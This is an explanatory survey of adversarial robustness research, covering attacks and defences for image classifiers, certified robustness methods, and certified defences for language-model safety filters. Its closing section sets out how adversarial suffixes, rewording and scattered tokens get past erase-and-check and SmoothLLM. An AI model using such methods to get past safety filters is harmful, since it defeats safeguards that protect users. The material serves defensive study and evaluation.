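Proving a theorem about attacks requires exact definitions of what counts as success for the attacker and what the attacker may do. Image research has both, at least for small changes to an image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that work on language models usually has neither. There is no formula for deciding which of a chatbot's answers are harmful, so Wolf and colleagues had to assume that a score for bad behaviour already exists in order to prove a result about it.

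Exact definitions have not settled the matter for images either. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists for well-separated classes, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of pictures. Shafahi and colleagues proved that none exists for classes that spread widely through the cube, which photographs do not. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs therefore remains possible in principle. Even a perfectly robust classifier would resist only the changes included in the definition, so an attacker could still fool it by rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the stop sign.

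The theorems also provide little information about how much effort an attack takes. Even if a harmful prompt is proven to exist, an attacker might find it in ten minutes or never find it. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot mostly needs to know which of these is true.

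## Image classifiers tested under attack

Image classifiers provide the most controlled evidence about robustness, because researchers can specify exactly what the attacker may do and check whether each attack worked. Much of the research uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a network with standard training classifies 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

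### Searching for the worst change

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It builds on the fast gradient sign method, but it replaces the single large step with many smaller ones and works out the directions again after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the network's loss for a small change in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, up or down. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value past the limit back to the nearest allowed one.

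Suppose a pixel starts at 120, can change by at most 8, and moves by 2 at each step. If brightening it increases the network's error, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, and darkening this one may now increase the error more. PGD can then move it back to 126, a correction that a single-step attack can't make. Ten steps are enough to cross the whole allowed range, from 112 to 128. Attackers often start from a random point in that range and repeat the search from several others, in case one search gets stuck.

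### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues used this attack to build a defence called adversarial training. It looks for the parameters that make the adversarial loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

This is a min-max problem, since the attacker's maximization is nested inside the developer's minimization. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. It repeats this with the next batch, attacking the adjusted network. With ten PGD steps per adjustment, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

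The method relies on a result from calculus. If the attack has found the worst allowed change, adjusting the parameters to lower the loss at that change also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, but when Mądry and colleagues started it from many random points, it kept reaching similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

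That prediction has held up well. Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of about 46% for their CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench, which uses stronger attacks developed later, lists it at 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images.

### Defences that only stopped the search

Most other early defences did much worse when researchers retested them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They added the detector to the attack's objective to find images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and defeated all ten methods.

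A year later Anish Athalye, working with Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The remaining two were both forms of adversarial training.

A defence can hide the gradient and leave the network just as vulnerable. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, 17 apart, before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 pushes a pixel to the next level in about 8 cases out of 17, and then the value that reaches the network changes by 17. On average the value still changes by 8, so the rounding barely reduces the damage an attacker can do.

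Athalye and colleagues got around this by keeping the rounding when they computed the network's answer but leaving it out when they computed the slopes. They called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For defences that add randomness, they averaged the slopes over many random draws.

Two checks can reveal when a defense hides the gradients that attacks use. An attack that can't use gradients should not do better than one that can, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed. If either check fails, the attack's search is probably broken, and the classifier's high score is weak evidence that it can resist attacks.

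A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to how the network responds to similar images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the defence as a warning to designers of new ones. On RobustBench, a network using it has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard test and 7.40% after further attacks, most of them random searches that use no gradients. An attack built specifically for the defence reduced the robust accuracy of a different network using it to 0.16%.

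That attack came from the 2020 study mentioned earlier, in which Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The result was more worrying than the earlier ones because the defenders knew by then that they should test with adaptive attacks, had tried to do so, and still overestimated their defences.

### A standard test

Results are hard to compare when every defence faces a different attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes two of them as PGD variants with different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but its gradient can vanish by accident. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged, but its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero. The other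 uses a ratio of score differences, in which the factor of 1,000 cancels out.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the classifier assign it to another class. The last, Square, works without gradients by changing random square patches of the image and keeping the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

An image counts as correctly classified under AutoAttack only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this with two of the attacks on 50 images. The network gets 46 of the unaltered images right. The cross-entropy attack fools it on 19 of those, and the ratio attack fools it on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 correct, or 52% of the 50 images. A simple PGD attack had left 58%.

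The choice of attack can also change which defence looks best. Gonçalves and colleagues tested several add-ons to an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. One of them, CAS, suppresses internal channels that carry mostly fragile patterns. The team's own add-on, A3, learns to weaken such signals instead of removing them.

| Attack | Adversarial training only | With CAS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
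| None | 85.04% | 82.45% | 84.37% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.96% | 56.81% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 50.02% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.93% | 57.01% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | 47.28% |

CAS appears to help slightly under PGD, but under AutoAttack the network does better without it. A3 improves the score by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3 under AutoAttack. A3 may well be a real improvement, but testing with PGD alone would have made it look about three times as large.

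AutoAttack has weaknesses too, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. It admits only those that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimization problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. They also invite outsiders to submit better attacks, and the leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

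Those two columns sometimes differ greatly. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on, removes small variations in a network's internal values around their averages, which, like rounding, can hide small slopes. Another add-on, a stable neural ODE, passes the image's internal representation through a differential equation designed to cancel out small disturbances. Both seemed to improve already robust networks until researchers attacked MeanSparse with BPDA and tested the neural ODE on images designed to fool its base network. The table uses RobustBench's figures to compare each protected network with its unprotected base.

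| Add-on and images | Base network, best known attack | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on an earlier leader, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the add-on made the network slightly less robust but improved its AutoAttack score. Hidden gradients therefore still inflate robustness scores, though now by a few percentage points instead of accounting for the whole score.

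For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems close to the strongest known attack. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduced an attack that better chooses which wrong class to aim for, and it succeeded on more images than AutoAttack against every robust network tested. But it lowered the leading CIFAR-100 score only from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

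*Beyond Accuracy* also mentions a criticism that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to detect. This is a weak objection to using AutoAttack to test classifiers. AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that an attacker who tried to evade them would often succeed.

### Progress, data and a possible ceiling

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of the gain had come by October 2020, when the best network on the leaderboard scored 65.87%. The current leader, from 2024, scores 73.71%. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but their network is not on the leaderboard.

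Much of the improvement came from more training data. A network of the same design as the one from October 2020, but trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, nearly 9 points lower. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also lower, by almost 6 points. This agrees with the theoretical result that robust classifiers may need far more examples than accurate ones.

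CIFAR-10's training set is small, so researchers now use image generators to produce more images. The leading network on RobustBench trained on 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train their vision transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of data. The transformer withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 56.85% of the test images when trained only on real images, and on 73.77% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

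More computation also helped, but the gain was small for the amount added. Wu and colleagues trained their larger network five times as long, which raised its AutoAttack score from 72.17% to 74.97%.

To find where this trend ends, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading network, measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding that robustness grows with scale but levels off near 90%.

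The ceiling is partly due to the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. CIFAR-10's images are tiny, and a change of 8/255 can sometimes make one stop looking like its original class. If the estimate is right, today's 74 or 75% should be compared with roughly 90% rather than 100%. Closing the remaining gap by scaling would still take a lot of compute, and the 90% figure is extrapolated well beyond any network yet trained.

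Zimmerli and colleagues looked at scale for a different kind of change. They tested 36 image models on alterations that people can easily see, such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and artistic styles. The models had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The average attack success rate, in percent, followed

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

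By this formula, the success rate falls from about 36% with the smallest dataset to 23% with the largest, which has more than 18,000 times as many images. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because larger datasets tended to be used with larger models. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

Data quality also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, which was trained on carefully selected data, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. These tests apply preset alterations rather than searching for each model's weakest point, so they measure how models cope with unusual images more than how they would fare against a determined attacker.

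### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely include an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust networks from four RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives the average gap in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Images and limit on the attacker | Robust networks | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind the median ordinary network | Behind the same or a similar design | Behind exactly the same design |
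|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the second row, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 would produce a distance of about 1.74, so a limit of 0.5 allows the attacker much less change overall, and networks lose less accuracy in resisting it.

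The gap between a robust network and the best ordinary network is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best networks often have newer designs and more training data. On ImageNet, the gap shrinks by about half when the ordinary network has the same design. Comparisons by design are more informative but still rough. For 94 of the 184 networks with a match, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published a score for an ordinary network of the exact design. On CIFAR-100, only ten networks have an exact match. Some robust networks also trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts didn't, which may hide part of the accuracy loss.

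The averages include many older networks. On unaltered images, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the 8/255 limit are only 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, compared with 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 network is the MeanSparse one, which scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The later correction of the AutoAttack score to 73.10% doesn't affect the accuracy gap.

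Newer methods further reduce the ordinary accuracy lost in making a network robust. On CIFAR-100, the network at the top of RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, gains almost 8 points of ordinary accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' network exceeds the RobustBench leader on both measures, with 82.45% ordinary accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy.

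Some training runs also lose ordinary accuracy without gaining robustness. Wu and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting for how strongly to penalize answers that change under attack. Raising the setting from 2 to 6 lowered their CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy by 2.1 points, and its robust accuracy also fell slightly. All of this supports the view that current methods cause much of the loss in ordinary accuracy, although it doesn't show that the loss can be eliminated.

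### Weak points behind the average

Robust accuracy is based on the worst change to each image, but it is still an average over images, so an attacker who can choose which image to alter may do much better than the score suggests. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes a test designed to find such weak points.

Researchers picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images that a small change was likely to push into another class. They gave each of these images, called canaries, the label of the most plausible wrong class, so a cat might be labeled "dog". They trained networks on the full training set, canaries included, using three kinds of adversarial training. For every canary whose wrong label a network had learned, they searched for a change of at most 8/255 that made the network predict the original class.

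| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Mądry and colleagues' method restored 61% of the learned canaries with half the usual limit. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss serious weaknesses. The evidence is suggestive, but the two success rates are not directly comparable. An attack on an ordinary image has to push the network from a right answer to a wrong one, whereas an attack on a canary pushes it back to the right answer, which agrees with everything else it has learned about cats and dogs.

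Jung and Szyller also argue that the test reveals differences between defences with similar robust accuracy. This claim is harder to accept, because each method learned a different share of the canaries. The restored canaries make up about 61%, 71% and 63% of all those planted, and these figures are much closer together. The test does show that a network's resistance varies a great deal from image to image, which a single percentage can't convey.

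### Whether tiny changes matter

The usual objection to this research is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes tiny. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop, recolour or partly cover it. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifts of hue and saturation cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers to below 10% without changing the objects' shapes or brightness. In their own experiment, six people identified more than 93% of images under geometric masks that made several models fail badly.

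Resistance to tiny changes doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but a developer can't count on it for any particular one. Training on visible changes has a similar limit. The networks Zimmerli and colleagues trained on images covered by masks learned to cope with masks of other shapes but not new colours.

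RobustBench defends the research partly by citing other uses, such as making networks easier to interpret. A stronger defense is that the problem remains unsolved even though it is about as easy as a security problem can be. The defender knows the exact limit on the attacker, has the attack software in advance, and needs to tell apart only ten kinds of object in very small pictures. More than 3,000 papers address adversarial robustness, yet the best networks still get about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Even if people would also misclassify a tenth of the altered images, they would correctly classify most of the ones the networks get wrong.

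The reply is a good reason to distrust claims of robustness against attackers who aren't limited to tiny changes, especially when the only evidence comes from the defence's designers. It doesn't show that tiny changes are a realistic threat, and a company worried about cropped or recoloured pictures should test for those directly.

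## What certified robustness proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount, called the radius, cannot alter the classifier's answer. It rules out every attack within that radius, however skilled the attacker. A failed attack proves little by comparison, because a better one may succeed.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which the certificate reaches a chosen radius. This share is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If proofs cover 55% of the images and the best attack leaves 70% right, the true figure is between 55% and 70%, and nobody knows whether the 15% that withstand the attack but have no proof are safe. A network may also be hard to fool even if nobody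 can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance to the boundary between classes, but that distance may be tiny.

### Checking a finished network

The most direct method, called verification, takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and tries to prove that no change to the image within that radius alters the network's answer. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If every unit stayed in the same state, on or off, the network would be a linear formula, and standard software could find the worst change exactly. But changing the image can switch units on or off. Thirty units that could go either way allow about a billion combinations, and a large network may have many thousands of such units.

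Good verifiers can skip most combinations, but not in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a fooling change exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every such network, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems.

Newer verifiers therefore use a rougher calculation, called a relaxation. They compute a range that is certain to include every score the network could produce but usually also includes some it couldn't. If the right class wins everywhere in that range, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown", though the image may still be safe.

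The simplest relaxation, interval bounds, carries only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit through the network. Suppose an input can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the final score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The two copies cancel, so the score is always 0.1. But interval bounds don't record that the two units are always equal, so the computed range for the score is −0.1 to 0.3, which doesn't prove that the score stays positive.

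Linear bounds solve this example because they describe each unit by straight-line formulas in the input, so the two copies cancel. They lose accuracy at ReLUs that could be on or off. If a ReLU's input can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper bound is the straight line joining its outputs at those two ends. At an input of 0 the real output is 0, but the bound allows outputs up to 0.5. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so a method that proves a lot about a small network may prove nothing about a deep one.

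### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing does not require analyzing the network's internals. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting system, not to the network alone.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest radius this method can guarantee in 2019. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive it by asking how the votes could be arranged to help the attacker most. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies of a cat picture come out as "cat". The attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The votes for "cat" drop fastest if they come from copies that were common around the old picture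 and are rare around the new one. For Gaussian noise, these are all the copies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. If the share behind it is $p$, the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the original picture, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the move, the share of votes for "cat" is still at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

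It falls to one half when the picture reaches the boundary, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.3, at least 87% of the votes still go to "cat". With $p = 0.8$ the radius is only 0.21.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the copies harder to recognize, which lowers $p$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically moves each copy by a total distance of about 14, or 24 times the radius in the example. Ordinary networks perform poorly with this much noise, so developers usually have to train the network on noisy images first.

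### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A third approach builds the proof into the network's design. A function has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. A developer who knows $L$ for the list of class scores can certify a prediction with one ordinary run of the network.

Suppose "cat" leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, and the attacker moves the image by a distance $d$. The list of scores then moves by at most $Ld$. The attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the cat score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. Each can then change by $Ld/\sqrt{2}$, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}Ld$. The answer can't change within

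$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.35.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the easiest bound on it, the product of all the layers' constants, is too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each triple a distance give a bound of 59,049, which would shrink the radius in the example to about 0.000006. The true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is hard.

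Developers can certify robustness by building networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as rotations, which leave all distances unchanged. They also have to train the network to produce large margins between the classes' scores, because a small margin certifies robustness only to tiny input changes, even when the constant is known.

### How small the radii are

Both radii measure straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The usual CIFAR-10 attacker, who may change every value by 8/255, can move an image by 1.74. That is three times the smoothing radius in the example and nearly five times the Lipschitz radius, so neither certificate covers that attacker. They also don't cover turning a single black pixel white, which moves the image by $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, because a pixel has three colour values.

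A common test radius for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or 0.14, in Euclidean distance. Making every value in a CIFAR-10 image brighter by one step on the 0-to-255 scale moves the image by 0.22, which is outside that radius. Still, attacks on ordinary networks often succeed with changes about as small as 0.14, so proving that none can succeed within the radius is an achievement.

Certifying a radius of 1.74 by smoothing is hard. With $\sigma = 0.25$, all but about two in a trillion noisy copies would have to receive the same label, and no realistic number of samples could confirm that. With $\sigma = 1$, 96% would be enough, but the noise's standard deviation would then equal the whole range from black to white.

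### Results from 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced the largest Lipschitz networks so far, with one to two billion parameters. Earlier designs were hard to scale because keeping every layer a rotation during training took a lot of computation. LipNeXt adjusts each rotation by a small further rotation, which it approximates to save computation, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. It also replaces convolutions, which networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels, with a step that shifts some of its internal channels by one position. The researchers prove that a convolution of the kind they consider preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

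*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce the computation smoothing requires and to remove the need for training on noisy images. The table compares the paper's reported results with its measurements of standard smoothing and with LipNeXt's results.

| Method | Images | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Reported certified robust accuracy |
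|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| Standard smoothing, noisy training | CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 0.5 | 41.4% |
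| Standard smoothing, noisy training | ImageNet | 56.5% | 1.0 | 34.6% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 0.5 | 81.1% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | ImageNet | 67.0% | 1.0 | 46.5% |

LipNeXt's two ImageNet results come from separate networks, each trained for a different radius. At a radius of 1, standard smoothing's certified accuracy is 12 percentage points higher than LipNeXt's, although the two were tested on different images.

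Size explains only part of LipNeXt's progress. Enlarging its ImageNet network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by about one point. At a radius of 0.14, LipNeXt leads BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, by 3.6 points when neither uses extra data, but by only half a point when BRONet also trains on generated images. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt without extra data lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii. Adding generated images removed this drop, just as they helped networks trained against attacks.

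The figures for Laplace-bridged smoothing are not proofs, although they look much better. The method runs the network once and uses a straight-line approximation to predict how noise would affect its scores. It then converts that prediction into a simple probability distribution and samples from it, which takes far less computation than running the network on noisy images. The statistical bound covers only the random error from sampling this distribution, not the difference between the distribution and the network's actual votes on noisy images. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one part of that difference, but it contains an unknown constant, and the method doesn't subtract this bound from the radius.

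The paper's own experiments suggest that approximating the vote gives very different results from taking it. Standard smoothing on CIFAR-10, with a network that hadn't trained on noisy images, got 8.4% right even at a radius of zero. The reported figure for Laplace-bridged smoothing with the same kind of network is 85.4%. Both figures are supposed to describe a vote over noisy copies, but only the first comes from taking that vote. The second relies on a straight-line approximation, which works for small changes, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, the setting in these tests, moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of about 28.

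### Computing cost and certainty

A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network. Lin and colleagues say a smoothing certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs. On a data-centre chip, they measured smoothing at 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and about two minutes per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, smoothing a small network took more than 11 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image. Laplace-bridged smoothing took 1.4 seconds, but it lacks a valid proof, so its result is only an estimate.

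Smoothing needs so many runs because nobody can compute the true share $p$ exactly, so the system has to infer a safe lower limit from a sample of votes. All $n$ copies agree with probability $p^n$. Setting this to 0.001 and solving for $p$ gives the lowest share that is still plausible, at 99.9% confidence, after a unanimous vote. That share determines the largest radius the system can prove with $n$ copies when $\sigma = 0.25$.

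| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on $p$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

A thousand times as much computation increases the radius only two and a half times.

At this confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing that risk to one in a billion shrinks the certified radius only from 0.95 to 0.88. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical and that Lipschitz networks are better because their guarantees are deterministic. Deterministic proofs also have a small gap, because they assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. The number of runs smoothing needs is a much better reason to prefer a Lipschitz network, especially for a system that has to answer at once.

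### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently labels a dog as a cat, it may have a valid certificate that it will give the same label to every similar picture. Certified robust accuracy excludes such errors because the tester has the correct labels. Those labels aren't available when the system is in use, and Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

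If an attacker has already altered the picture by less than the certified radius, the original picture also lies within that radius and must get the same answer, so the attack did not change the result. But an attacker who makes a larger change can push the picture far into the wrong class, and the system will then certify the wrong answer with a large radius.

A system can refuse suspicious inputs instead of certifying its answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the fact that a small change to an image can't move it far past the boundary between classes. If an attacker moves a correctly classified image by at most $\varepsilon$, the wrong class can lead by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. A system that refuses every image whose top class leads by that amount or less will catch every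 successful attack within the limit, but it will also refuse ordinary images on which the network is unsure.

For standard networks without a useful Lipschitz constant, the researchers estimate one from the area around each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack they tried within the limit, and 62–82% of those attacks also met the conditions for a proof. These percentages cover only the attacks tested, so a new attack could fail to meet those conditions. False alarms are a bigger problem. At a limit of 0.5, one detector refused 93.6% of normal images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, which would still be too many for most uses.

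None of these proofs covers changes outside its definition, such as a slight rotation, which can change a photograph's pixels by much more than any of the radii above. Researchers can certify robustness to rotations separately because they can measure a rotation by its angle. Text has no agreed measure of how much a change alters meaning. Adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while translating it into French changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

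### Certificates for language models

Researchers have therefore certified simpler properties for text, such as resistance to a limited number of added or replaced tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called erase-and-check. It protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe against an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens of distracting text to the end of a harmful request. The system checks the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, checking after each removal, until it has removed $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

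If the attacker added no more than $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that recognizes that request as harmful will also block the attacked prompt. The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests and can be measured without running any attacks. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier trained for the task. With $d = 20$, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the classifier.

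The method needs more computation when the attacker has more freedom. For a 100-token prompt, defending against a 20-token addition at the end takes 21 checks. That rises to about 1,800 if the added block can be anywhere, and to about 1.3 billion if the attacker can scatter six tokens through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, even with a small classifier and short test prompts. More checks also increase the chance of a false alarm.

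The guarantee covers only text added to a request that the filter recognizes, so an attacker can get around it by rewording the request. The guarantee can also force the filter to block harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that adding 20 tokens is enough to make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check must still block that prompt, because removing the ending exposes the original request.

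Smoothing for text raises a different difficulty. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. If a random copy of an attack fails with probability $\alpha$, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\Pr[\text{at least half of the copies fail}]=\sum_{j\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}$$

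SmoothLLM runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy independently defeats an attack with probability $\alpha$, and the defense succeeds if at least half of them do. With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it succeeds only 37% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single copy. The calculation is correct, but $\alpha$ depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change.

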